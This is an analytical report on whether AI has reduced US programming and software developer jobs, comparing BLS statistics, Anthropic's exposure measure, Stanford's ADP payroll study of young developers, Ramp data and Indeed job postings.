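In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the number of computer programming jobs had fallen by 27.5%, to its lowest level since 1980. Slashdot's version of the story, *US Programming Jobs Plunge 27.5% in Two Years*, added that the number of software developers had fallen by only 0.3%.

The 27.5% fall in the headline was for programmers, and applying it to everyone who writes software would greatly overstate the job losses. Employment of software developers fell by 0.3%, or about 5,000 of 1.7 million jobs, whereas a 27.5% fall would have meant about 470,000. At the sizes in the employer survey, the two occupations together would have shrunk by about 2%, or by about 4% even if there were 300,000 programmers.

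AI could still have caused part of the fall in programmer employment. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution said that the jump in programmers' unemployment looked "at least partly like an early, visible labor market effect of AI", according to Slashdot. But the occupation shrank just as sharply after the dot-com boom, two decades before AI tools could write useful code. The number of full-time programmers fell 29%, from 689,000 in 2000 to 492,000 in 2003, according to FRED's *Employed full time*. A steep fall in programmer employment is therefore not enough to show that AI caused it.

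### What the official sources ask

The table shows how the four main federal sources cover programmers. The sample sizes are rough estimates, explained below.

| Source | How often | Programmers in the sample | What it says about lost jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational employment survey | Yearly figures | About 30,000 | Nothing |
| Household survey | Monthly | About 100 | Whether unemployed people lost or left a job, but not whether AI was involved |
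| Displaced workers survey | Every two years | About 100, of whom perhaps 10 lost a job | A broad reason, with no option for technology |
| Ten-year projections | Yearly | No sample of their own | Expected net change only |

For the **occupational employment survey**, the BLS asks employers how many people they have in each occupation and what they pay them. Every year it contacts two groups of about 187,000 workplaces each, and it combines three years of answers. For the May 2025 figures it approached about 1.1 million workplaces, and 66% of those still in business and within the survey's scope responded. The sampled workplaces employed about 55% of the country's workers. If programmers were spread among them like other workers, the responses would cover about a third of all programmers, or roughly 30,000 people.

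This survey has by far the largest sample of programmers, but its results arrive slowly. The May 2025 figures, which the BLS published on 15 May 2026, predate the wave of AI-attributed job cuts in spring 2026. Some of the answers used to produce them date from mid-November 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Combining three years of answers makes the estimates steadier, but a sudden fall in employment would show up only gradually.

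The survey also leaves out self-employed people, and it counts people who have jobs, not people who lost them. If a bank dismissed 50 programmers and a hospital hired 50, the total would stay the same. The figures can still be used to test claims that employment has collapsed. Lemire (2026) points out in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that the United States had more software developers relative to its population in 2025 than in 2021. That makes mass job losses among developers before mid-2025 unlikely, but it doesn't show what happened in 2026.

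**The household survey**, officially the Current Population Survey, is much more up to date but has no question about AI. Each month, interviewers ask people in about 60,000 households whether they have a job, what kind of work they do and, if unemployed, whether they lost or left their last job.

The sample is also too small to follow programmers from month to month. It includes about one US household in 2,000, and not all respond, so an occupation of 300,000 people would have roughly 100 members in the sample. If one more of them lost a job, the measured unemployment rate would rise by about a percentage point. This is why the 27.5% figure comes from comparing 12-month averages.

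The BLS publishes a monthly unemployment rate for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole. It was 3.4% in May 2025, up from 2.5% a year earlier, according to YCharts' *US Unemployment Rate*. But that group has about 5.3 million employees, from data scientists to help-desk staff, and fewer than 2% of them are computer programmers in the employer survey. Programmers' unemployment could double without visibly changing the group's rate.

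Household surveys find far more programmers than employers report. Data USA's *Computer programmers*, which draws on a larger Census Bureau household survey, gives 297,506 for 2024, about three times the employer count. The margins of error, about 12,000 for men and 6,000 for women, are far too small to explain the difference. Self-employment doesn't explain it either, since only about 6% of programmers work for themselves. The most likely reason is that people describe their own jobs in household surveys, while employers classify the jobs in employer surveys. People who call themselves programmers may well have employers who classify them as software developers.

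Of the federal statistics, the displaced workers survey comes closest to measuring why programmers lose their jobs. Every two years, the household survey includes extra questions for people who lost a job in the previous three years. Respondents can say that their employer closed or moved, that there wasn't enough work, or that the employer abolished their position. The survey also records what kind of job they lost.

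A programmer whose work went to AI would probably choose "position abolished", but so would one whose employer had dropped a product. The sample also has only about 100 programmers, so if a tenth of them had lost a job in those three years, the result would rest on about ten people. Adding a question about AI would help for large groups of workers but wouldn't produce a reliable number for computer programmers.

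### The projections for 2025 to 2035

Each year the BLS projects how many people will work in each of about 800 occupations ten years later. In August 2026 it projected that the number of computer programmers would fall by 8,100 by 2035 and the number of software developers would rise by 174,700. Both figures are net changes from all causes, so the 8,100 is not an estimate of jobs lost to AI.

International Business Times reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) includes automation, including AI, among its reasons for the expected fall. In the previous year's edition of *Computer Programmers*, the BLS explained that it expected companies to automate repetitive programming tasks and some higher-skilled programming to move to other workers, such as software developers. Part of the expected decline is therefore work moving between two occupations that many people wouldn't distinguish.

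The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI, robotics, internet-connected devices and computer security to create strong demand for developers. AI may also make software cheaper to produce, which could lead customers to buy more of it. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) made this argument in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, using information from June 2024. They accepted that higher productivity might outweigh the extra demand, but saw no clear evidence that it would.

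The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since lowered its growth projection for developers. It previously projected 17.9% growth from 2023 to 2033, and now projects 10.2% from 2025 to 2035. The newer projection has about 103,000 fewer developers in 2035 than the older one had in 2033.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) makes only cautious allowance for AI in its employment projections. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the BLS assumes that technology and productivity will advance at about their historical pace, and generally departs from this only where it finds convincing evidence. The agency acknowledges that AI could speed up progress. Machovec and colleagues write that the methods "are not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change".

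That caution has worked well in some cases. In the 2010s the BLS made no adjustment for self-driving trucks, and the number of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. The BLS did adjust for digital cameras, but it greatly underestimated their effect. It projected that employment of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% from 2004 to 2014, but employment fell by two thirds.

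Programming jobs may already be disappearing faster than the BLS projected. The edition published in 2025 listed 121,200 programming jobs in 2024 and projected 113,900 in 2034. The next edition listed only 110,800 in 2025, so the occupation had apparently shrunk more in one year than the BLS had expected in ten. Some of that drop may come from revised estimates or from employers reclassifying programmers as developers, so it doesn't show that 10,400 people lost their jobs. But it is a good reason to think the occupation could shrink by more than 7% over the next ten years.

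### Why cuts at technology companies are a poor substitute

There is no official count of job cuts among programmers. Technology companies announced 171,501 job cuts from January to October 2026, but those can't all be computer programmers as federal statistics define them, because the figure is well above the total number of programmers in either the employer survey or the projections. The figure could be a count of programmers and developers together, since it is almost a tenth of their combined workforce, but there are two reasons to reject that reading too.

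Technology companies cut many kinds of jobs besides programming. Salesforce's 4,000 cuts in 2025, for example, were in customer support. The figure of 171,501 also covers all stated reasons, not only AI, and some of those jobs may be abroad or may never be cut.

Many programmers and developers work outside the technology industry. Federal figures don't clearly support International Business Times' description of technology as the sector where most programmers work. Computer systems design firms and software publishers together employ 39% of software developers, and they employed 35% of computer programmers in 2024. Finance and insurance employ 11% of developers, more than software publishers do. The Challenger count may define technology more broadly. Adding all of manufacturing, which includes computer and chip makers, would bring the shares to 47% of developers and 42% of programmers. Including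 companies that run search engines and social networks would raise them further, but a large share of the people who write software would still work elsewhere. Visa, for example, is a payments company, and it cut about 2,600 jobs, mainly in technology and product teams.

The figure could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of cuts among programmers and developers, and nobody can tell which without a breakdown by occupation.

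### Anthropic's measure of AI exposure

In March 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published a measure of which occupations' tasks people already use AI for, called "observed exposure". Computer programmers ranked first, with about 75% of their tasks covered, according to International Business Times. Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk* reports that customer service representatives and financial analysts were also among the most exposed.

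The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes how Anthropic's researchers, Massenkoff and McCrory, built their measure of AI exposure. They matched the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation with what people ask Claude to do, in conversations and through automated requests from software. They counted only work-related uses, and only tasks that a language model could in theory speed up. They gave more weight to tasks that people tended to hand over to Claude entirely than to tasks people worked on with its help. They then combined the tasks into a score for each occupation.

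The data behind the 75% record what people asked Claude to do, not their occupations. The figure doesn't mean that AI does three quarters of programmers' work, or that three quarters of programmers use it. A request for help with code can match a task on the programmers' list whether it comes from a software developer, a student or an accountant. The employer survey counts 18 developers for every programmer, so much of the activity behind the programmers' score probably comes from people in other occupations.

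Anthropic also sells AI coding tools, so it benefits commercially if people believe its models can do a programmer's work. Its data may be skewed toward that conclusion even if the researchers were scrupulous, because coding tools attract customers who write code. The ranking is still plausible, though the exact percentage deserves less trust. Programming is unusually suitable for AI because code is text and a computer can often test whether it works.

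Anthropic's study found little sign of job losses. According to Digital Watch, unemployment had remained largely unchanged since late 2022, although early data showed slower hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs. A count of dismissed programmers would not capture an effect on hiring. Stanford's payroll data are also consistent with slower hiring, with employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 down about 20% since 2024.

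High exposure may or may not reduce employment. Suppose the covered tasks take up 75% of a programmer's time and AI halves the time they need. The same amount of software would then take 37.5% less labor. Employers could eliminate more than a third of the jobs if demand for software stayed the same, but they would need as many programmers as before if demand rose 60%. An exposure score doesn't measure demand or show whether the remaining tasks, such as working out what a customer wants, would delay the rest.

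In August 2026, the BLS sorted occupations into four levels of AI exposure, using Anthropic's measure, one from Microsoft and three older estimates of what AI could do in theory. It warned that exposure "does not imply job loss". Web developers and customer service representatives are both in the highest category, according to TechInformed, but the BLS expects the number of web developers to grow by nearly 4% by 2035 and the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5%.

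## Stanford's payroll study of young developers

At a large group of US companies, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while the number of older developers grew. Three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found this in payroll records. Their study is the best evidence available on young developers, because federal household surveys include too few of them to track from month to month. The records show that companies hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but not how much of this was due to AI. The economists' best arguments for an AI effect are weaker for developers than for exposed occupations in general.

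Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published their first results in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2025, using records up to July. The November 2025 version added two more months of data, and the August 2026 version runs to June 2026. The title refers to the canaries that miners once took underground because gas affected the birds before it affected people.

### The payroll records

ADP runs the payroll for companies with more than 26 million US workers. The economists use only companies with records for every month since January 2021, so the numbers don't change just because ADP gains or loses a client. These companies have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. In the study's first version, 250,000 to 350,000 of those employees were aged 22 to 25. The federal household survey, by comparison, reaches about 50,000 employed people of all ages.

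The economists divide workers into six age groups: 22 to 25, 26 to 30, 31 to 34, 35 to 40, 41 to 49, and 50 and over. ADP matches job titles to federal occupations, but about 30% of employees have no title on record. The first version of the study left these people out. For the latest version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled in missing occupations from the same worker's earlier or later records where they could. Employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations was 12% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022 with the missing occupations filled in, and 8% lower without that step.

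The sample overrepresents manufacturers, wholesalers, large companies and jobs exposed to AI compared with the US economy. Very few of the companies have under ten employees, and none were founded after January 2021. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, twice as fast as payrolls nationwide, possibly because companies that survive for years tend to be growing.

ADP also gives money to the Stanford lab where the authors work, and it can review the paper to protect confidential information. ADP has no obvious reason to prefer one result over another. Outsiders can't check the underlying records, though the lab publishes results by occupation every month.

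### Ranking occupations by AI exposure

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by their exposure to AI and split them into fifths. They mainly use exposure ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Eloundou's team had GPT-4 rate how far a language model could take over or speed up each task in the federal occupational database, and checked the ratings against human ones.

The most exposed fifth includes software developers, computer programmers, customer service representatives, accountants and chief executives. Cleaners, plumbers and home health aides are in the least exposed fifth. The ratings measure what AI could do, so an occupation can rank high even if few people in it use AI.

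### How the comparison removes a company's own troubles

Suppose a bank with many young programmers has a bad year and stops hiring. Employment in exposed jobs would fall for reasons unrelated to AI. To deal with this, the economists compare more and less exposed jobs within the same company:

1. They take one age group and count each company's employees in each exposure fifth, month by month.
2. They measure how each count has changed since November 2022.
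3. They remove the percentage change that all of the company's exposure groups have in common in a given month.
4. They combine what is left across companies, which gives the change in exposed jobs relative to the least exposed ones.

A regression does all of this at once, separately for each age group:

log(expected employment in company *f*, exposure group *q*, month *t*) = *a*(*f*,*q*) + *b*(*f*,*t*) + *g*(*q*,*t*)

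*a* is the company's usual level of employment in that exposure group, and *b* is the change that affects all its exposure groups equally in that month. The result of interest is *g*, the remaining difference between an exposure group and the least exposed one. It equals zero in November 2022 by definition. The logarithm turns percentage changes into amounts that can be added, so a 10% drop in employment counts the same at a company with 50 employees as at one with 50,000.

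The numbers in this example are invented. A company loses a big customer and cuts back.

| Invented company | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 25, least exposed jobs | 100 | 90 | down 10% |
| Ages 22 to 25, most exposed jobs | 100 | 72 | down 28% |
| Ages 35 to 40, least exposed jobs | 200 | 180 | down 10% |
| Ages 35 to 40, most exposed jobs | 200 | 180 | down 10% |

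Among the young workers, exposed jobs are at 72% of their old level and the least exposed jobs are at 90%. Dividing 0.72 by 0.90 gives 0.80, a relative decline of 20%. The natural logarithm of 0.80 is about -0.22, which economists call a decline of 22 log points. For the older group, the same division gives 1, so there is no relative decline. In both groups, the division removes the effect of the lost customer.

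The method can't remove a shock that affects only some of a company's jobs. If this company had moved its entry-level programming to another country, the regression would show the same 20% decline, and nothing in the payroll records would distinguish it from an effect of AI.

### From 13% to 19%

The three versions have different headline figures, and only those of 2025 measure the same thing.

| | August 2025 | November 2025 | August 2026 |
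|---|---|---|---|
| Records up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
| Headline figure, ages 22 to 25 | 13% relative decline | 16% relative decline | 19% gap |
| Basis of the headline | Within companies | Within companies | All companies pooled |
| Within-company decline, most exposed fifth | 12 log points | 15 log points | 5 to 7 log points |

The 19% comes from a simpler calculation that does not adjust for what happened at each company. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. On this measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

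Young people's employment in these jobs fell by 11%, and growth elsewhere accounts for the rest of the 19% gap. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. This fits the finding of economy-wide studies that AI has not displaced workers on a large scale.

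The within-company estimate has become much weaker since 2025. With the original rules for choosing companies, the decline in the most exposed fifth has shrunk from 12 log points to 5 and is no longer statistically significant. With looser rules, it is 7 log points and significant. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that improvements to their data made these estimates more sensitive to how companies are chosen, and that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

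The second most exposed fifth now has the larger decline, 11 to 13 log points. If AI were the main cause, the effect should be largest in the most exposed jobs, which include software development. The exposure ratings are rough, so this isn't decisive, but it counts against reading the 19% as the effect of AI.

The 2025 percentages also don't quite match the declines in log points. A decline of 15 log points is 14%, not the 16% in the November abstract, and a decline of 12 log points is 11%, not 13%. The higher percentages are how much employment in the exposed jobs would have to grow to catch up, so the researchers may have converted the figures the wrong way round. The difference is too small to change the finding.

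The gap may not extend beyond ADP's clients. The economists compared the payroll records with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the payroll records but only 2 in the survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources were close, at 23 and 21 points. Many developers work in those industries, so the payroll evidence is probably more reliable for them than for young workers in general.

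### Fewer hires, not more departures

The gap comes from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone appears on a company's payroll who wasn't there a month earlier, and a departure when someone disappears from it. To get hiring and departure rates, they divide each total over a year by the number of employees at the start. Since 2022, both rates have fallen for all age groups. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, but hiring fell further in the most exposed jobs.

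Departures include both resignations and layoffs, so a fall in resignations could hide some additional layoffs. Additional layoffs would fit the rise in California's unemployment claims. But employment in this age group can also fall without layoffs if companies hire too few graduates to replace the people who turn 26 and leave the group. By June 2026, about nine in ten of those who had been 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26.

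The study therefore measures something the Challenger count almost entirely misses, so the 19% gap can't confirm the 121,401 AI-attributed cuts or be added to them.

Even without AI, a general hiring slowdown would hurt young people in AI-exposed jobs more than most. These jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and young people's employment in them depends heavily on new hiring. The Stanford researchers reply that they find a similar gap in occupations that don't usually require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

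### Pay, and how people use AI

The economists found little difference in base pay by age or exposure, though one might expect pay to fall if employers wanted fewer young workers in exposed jobs. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income, so the data could miss some of any fall in pay. Employers also tend to avoid cutting salaries, even when they need fewer people.

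Young software developers were a slight exception. For a time after ChatGPT's release, their base pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers. This may only be because companies mostly stopped hiring lower-paid engineers, which would increase the average even if nobody's pay went up.

The study's most direct evidence for an AI effect comes from comparing occupations by how people use Claude. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude as automating when people hand over a task and as augmenting when they work on it with the model, learn from it or have it check their work. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use. The difference was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and smaller still for older workers. Augmenting use was not associated with a decline at any age, and for workers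 over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth.

This is hard to explain by interest rates or a general slowdown, because the effects of neither should depend on how people use Claude. But the distinction between automating and augmenting is blurry for programming. Under Anthropic's definitions, someone who pastes in an error message and asks for a fix is automating, while someone who asks whether a database query is correct is augmenting. A programmer could easily do both within an hour. The usage data also date from 2025 and 2026, after much of the fall in young developers' employment had already happened.

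### The "about 20%" figure for young developers

The often-quoted fall of about 20% refers to employment among software developers aged 22 to 25. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that it had declined by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025. ADP Research gives the same dates, and adds that employment was mostly flat for developers aged 26 to 30 and grew for older ones.

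The confusion over dates comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. A highlight at the start of its economy chapter puts the fall in employment at nearly 20% "from 2024". This is evidently a mistake, since the chapter later cites the payroll study for a fall of close to 20% from the 2022 peak by September 2025.

News reports repeated one date or the other. CIO Dive (2026) reported a fall of nearly 20% from 2024, while Batycka (2026), in *Software Developer Jobs Have Dropped 20% Since 2022*, dated it from late 2022. The difference matters because a 20% fall in about a year, just as AI coding tools were becoming useful, would be much stronger evidence that AI was the cause than the same fall over nearly three years.

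The 20% also differs from the 16% and the 19% because it is the actual fall in the number of young developers employed at the companies in the sample, with no comparison group or adjustment for other causes. It is measured from a peak, which makes the fall as large as possible, and it covers software developers, not computer programmers.

### Other explanations for the decline

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen wrote in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) that the steep decline among young developers "is a consequence of various factors". They have tested several of these, mostly for exposed occupations as a whole.

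Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, is among the sources suggesting that this could explain the pattern. The Stanford researchers reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be among the least exposed to AI. Adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity barely changes their estimate of the relative decline in the most exposed fifth, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked.

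That answer is good for receptionists and accountants but weaker for developers. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may be a poor guide to software companies that had relied on cheap funding until 2022.

Over-hiring during the pandemic is an even more obvious explanation for developers. To test it, the economists removed all computer occupations from the data, and the estimate for young workers fell only from 19.3 points to 19.0. Removing technology companies lowered it to 16.6. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that "you still get this effect" however the data are divided.

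This shows that the pattern isn't confined to technology, but it can't show why employment fell among young developers, because the test excludes them. Young customer service agents also did badly, but over-hiring could still explain the fall among young developers.

The authors also point out that the pandemic boom in exposed jobs had already ended by November 2022. Relative to the least exposed jobs, employment of young workers in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 percentage points up to mid-2020, then returned to its earlier level, and has since fallen about 17 points below it. But employment of young developers peaked in late 2022, so their correction was just beginning when ChatGPT came out.

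A tax change that took effect in 2022 also made developers more expensive to employ in the short run, because companies could no longer immediately deduct research spending, including the cost of developing software. The study's answer is again that its results hold without technology companies and computer occupations, but this answer has the same weakness as before. A better reason to doubt that tax explains everything is that the rule applied to developers of all ages, while employment fell only among the youngest. Even so, a company short of cash might well stop hiring graduates before it lays off people who know its systems.

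There is less evidence on offshoring. Work that people can do from home is also easier to send abroad, so the economists looked separately at occupations that can't be done remotely. Young workers in those more exposed to AI, such as bank tellers and receptionists, also fell behind. The authors conclude that outsourcing can't be the only cause of the overall pattern. But software development can be done from almost anywhere, and the economists didn't measure how many programming jobs companies moved abroad.

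Timing is the most serious problem for the AI explanation. According to Stanford HAI, Frank and colleagues (2026) found from LinkedIn profiles and unemployment insurance records that conditions in AI-exposed jobs began to worsen in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. AI was also still poor at programming in 2023, when it could solve only 4.4% of the problems in SWE-bench, a widely used test of software engineering, compared with 71.7% a year later. Some managers may have stopped hiring in anticipation, but AI can hardly have been doing the work of many junior developers in 2023.

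Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly concede this. Once they adjust for changes at each company, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier fall at least partly to other causes. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the later decline, because the tools became much better at programming that year, but it can't have caused the whole 20% decline.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the result more than adjusting for any other factor the authors tested. The relative decline shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points among companies with records since 2018, and from 19 to 6 among those with records since 2021, where it is no longer statistically significant. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have a degree, which probably include software development, employment of young people fell overall and exposure to AI made little difference.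 Young developers may therefore have been hurt partly by a weak job market for graduates in general, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their education.

The Stanford researchers reply that AI's effect on jobs could work through education, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. Either reading could be right, and the payroll records aren't enough to tell which.

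For developers, over-hiring and higher interest rates are the most likely causes of the early fall, and AI probably contributed from 2024 onward. The paper's tests can't show how much of the 20% fall was due to each.

### Studies that agree and disagree

Government records support the basic pattern. Tucker (2026) examined these records by age and industry in the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the paper found that fewer young people were starting jobs in industries exposed to AI, and that interest rates explained little of the difference. The records cover far more employers than ADP's data but don't include occupations, so they can't distinguish a young developer at a bank from a young teller.

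Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, reached a different conclusion using online professional profiles and job postings. They found that much of the link between AI exposure and weak hiring of juniors disappears after accounting for remote work. Companies may be less willing to hire beginners when few experienced colleagues are in the office to train them.

The Stanford economists repeated this analysis with ADP's records and found the opposite, that AI exposure mattered and remote work didn't. By 2025, each standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with a drop of 1.5 percentage points since 2019 in the share of new hires who were young. But 0.6 points of that drop had appeared by 2022, before AI could have had much effect. The two teams also define a junior differently, one by age and the other by job seniority. Since the choice of data reverses the answer, neither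 result is strong evidence about remote work.

In June 2026, a study by Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs seemed to contradict the Stanford findings. The researchers matched AI spending records with public professional profiles for 21,559 US companies, from January 2021 to February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Heavy AI Spenders Are Adding Workers, Not Cutting Them*. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* reports that companies that adopted AI had 10.2% more employees two years later. The growth came entirely from the heaviest spenders, whose entry-level staff grew by 12%. Light spenders had no statistically significant change.

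Ramp sells corporate cards and what HRD's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* calls an AI finance platform, so it benefits if businesses think that spending on AI leads to growth. The bigger problem is that AI adopters were already larger, faster-growing and more likely to have venture capital than other companies, according to a Ramp passage quoted in the forum post *Ramp data shows heavy AI adopters hire more*. A startup that has just raised $50 million will probably buy more AI and hire more people, even if the AI doesn't cause the hiring.

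The Ramp result is still useful evidence against the idea that companies using AI heavily must be getting rid of their junior staff. It and Stanford's result can both be true, because Ramp compares companies, while Stanford compares occupations in a sample with very few small businesses and no recent startups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that some entry-level jobs may have moved to companies outside their data. If a bank stops hiring junior developers and a two-year-old startup hires them instead, the payroll study records only the bank's decision.

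## Indeed's job postings and the recovery in experienced hiring

Employers were advertising about 28% more software development jobs on Indeed in October 2026 than in May 2025, but about 67% fewer than at the 2022 peak. Most of the growth up to May 2026 was in senior roles, which fits the fall in employment among young developers. But not every advertised job leads to a hire, and separate data show that US companies were still hiring fewer software engineers each year up to April 2026.

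### How Indeed builds the index

Indeed's job postings index tracks how many job ads are open on the site at a given time, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the company's research arm. It includes every open ad, whether the employer posted it yesterday or three months ago. FRED's *Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), from the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes the method, which amounts to three steps:

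1. Indeed averages the number of open ads over the latest seven days, which smooths out weekends.
2. It compares the result with the level on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic, which it sets at 100.
3. It removes the usual seasonal ups and downs, using the patterns of 2017, 2018 and 2019. If software ads normally fell by 5% in late December in those years, a 5% fall in December 2026 would leave the index unchanged.

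Indeed seasonally adjusts the postings for each field separately. The adjustment assumes employers still hire at the same times of year as they did before the pandemic. If they don't, the index can rise or fall between, say, May and October for that reason alone. Comparing the same month in different years mostly avoids the problem.

### Recovering and still depressed

The peak, the low and the October figure below come from International Business Times, and the other figures come from FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026) and earlier releases of that series.

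| Date | Index (1 February 2020 = 100) | Compared with the 2022 peak | Compared with the May 2025 low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, 2022 | 233.8 | | |
| 7 February 2025 | 66.0 | 72% lower | 8% higher |
| Low, May 2025 | 61.1 | 74% lower | |
| 5 December 2025 | 67.4 | 71% lower | 10% higher |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 | 69% lower | 18% higher |
| October 2026 | 78.1 | 67% lower | 28% higher |

At 78.1, Indeed's index of job postings for developers is 28% above its low of 61.1 but 67% below its peak of 233.8. It has regained 17 of the 172.7 points it lost. Both "recovering" and "depressed" can therefore accurately describe the market for developers.

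The peak is a poor baseline, though, because 2022 was unusual. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) found that software had the biggest boom and bust in vacancies of any field, and that no other field's vacancies more than doubled in 2022. February 2020 is a fairer comparison. By October 2026, software ads had recovered 44% of the gap between their low and their February 2020 level, and would have to grow by another 28% to reach that level. Ads for all jobs were already back to their February 2020 level in June 2026, when Indeed Hiring Lab's index, on which February 2020 is 100, stood at 101.0 for all jobs and about 73 for software development.

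In a July 2026 report, Indeed Hiring Lab found that software job ads had risen "almost 15%" since late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits code with little supervision. This often-quoted figure is smaller than the growth since the low in May 2025, because the index was still falling in February. Ads for all jobs fell by 7% over the same period as the 15% rise, so software's share of all ads grew by almost a quarter.

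The recovery continued after that report. Gioino (2026), in *Economic expansions don't die of old age; they're murdered*, describes a November 2026 report by Indeed and Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. In September, Indeed's index for all jobs was higher than a year earlier for the first time since 2022. The growth came from fields that had been holding the index back, including software development, banking and engineering. A year earlier, Indeed had expected the stall to last through 2026.

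### How senior the growth was

Senior roles accounted for 71% of the net increase in software job postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's report on software. The groups overlap, since a posting for a "senior AI engineer" belongs to both.

Senior roles' 71% share of the growth may mostly reflect their large share of software ads. In a report on all industries two weeks later, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) put senior roles at 69.3% of software ads in the first quarter of 2026, and entry-level roles at only 4.5%. If both reports use the same definition of "senior", senior ads grew by about 19% over the year and other software ads by about 17%.

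But they may not mean the same thing, because the report on software doesn't define the word. Earlier Indeed Hiring Lab research found that 42% of tech ads in the second quarter of 2025 required at least five years' experience. If senior roles were 42% of software ads, the same 71% would mean senior ads had grown by about 35% and the rest by only 8%. The headline figure could therefore reflect a broad recovery or a very uneven one, depending on the definition. Either way, ads below senior level increased, but the report doesn't separate beginners from people with a few years' experience.

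The 69.3% comes from a method that Indeed adopted in 2026. An algorithm classifies each job by the tasks and required training described in the ad, instead of relying on the title or the stated years of experience. Entry-level jobs typically require up to one year of experience, mid-level jobs two to four, and senior jobs five or more. When Indeed's staff checked a random sample from all fields, about 95% of the classifications were correct. That is accurate enough for most purposes but not for entry-level software ads, whose share is smaller than the 5% error rate.

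Employers' preference for experience predates the recovery. In early 2025, ads for senior and managerial tech jobs were 19% below their pre-pandemic level, while ads for standard and junior jobs were 34% below. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of tech ads rose 9 percentage points, while the mid-level share fell 7.7 points and the entry-level share fell just over one. So people with two to four years' experience also have reason to worry, although one point is a considerable loss for beginners, who had few ads to start with.

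The same split exists outside software. Across all occupations, ads for senior jobs were 13.5% higher in May 2026 than in January 2025, while mid-level and entry-level ads were 6.7% and 6.3% lower. By the November report, senior ads were up 19.2% since January 2025 and the other two groups were down about 4% each. The gap was still widening, but ads for less experienced workers had also started to recover.

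In the same report, total job ads were 12% to 15% above their pre-pandemic level in Dallas, Austin and Houston, but about 15% below it in New York and about 30% below it in Seattle and San Francisco. These figures combine all occupations and levels of experience, so they don't show how beginners in New York were doing. But a graduate looking for a first job in New York, Seattle or San Francisco faced a weak local market as well as employers' preference for experience.

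### Other counts of openings

Extern, a job-tracking firm, counted roughly 174,000 live ads for a "software engineer" in October 2026, up from about 139,000 in July, according to International Business Times. Its count rose 25% in three months, whereas Indeed's index rose about 8% between the start of May and October. Extern's figure is probably a poor guide to how fast ads grew, because the article doesn't explain how the firm finds ads, removes duplicates or adjusts for the season. If Extern added new websites to its search over the summer, the count would have risen without any new jobs.

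*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) is much less encouraging. Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter for the technology industry, used data from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 tech companies worldwide. Open engineering roles grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% over the year to November 2026, when there were fewer than in March. Rachitsky also runs a job board that uses TrueUp's data, so he has no obvious reason to understate demand.

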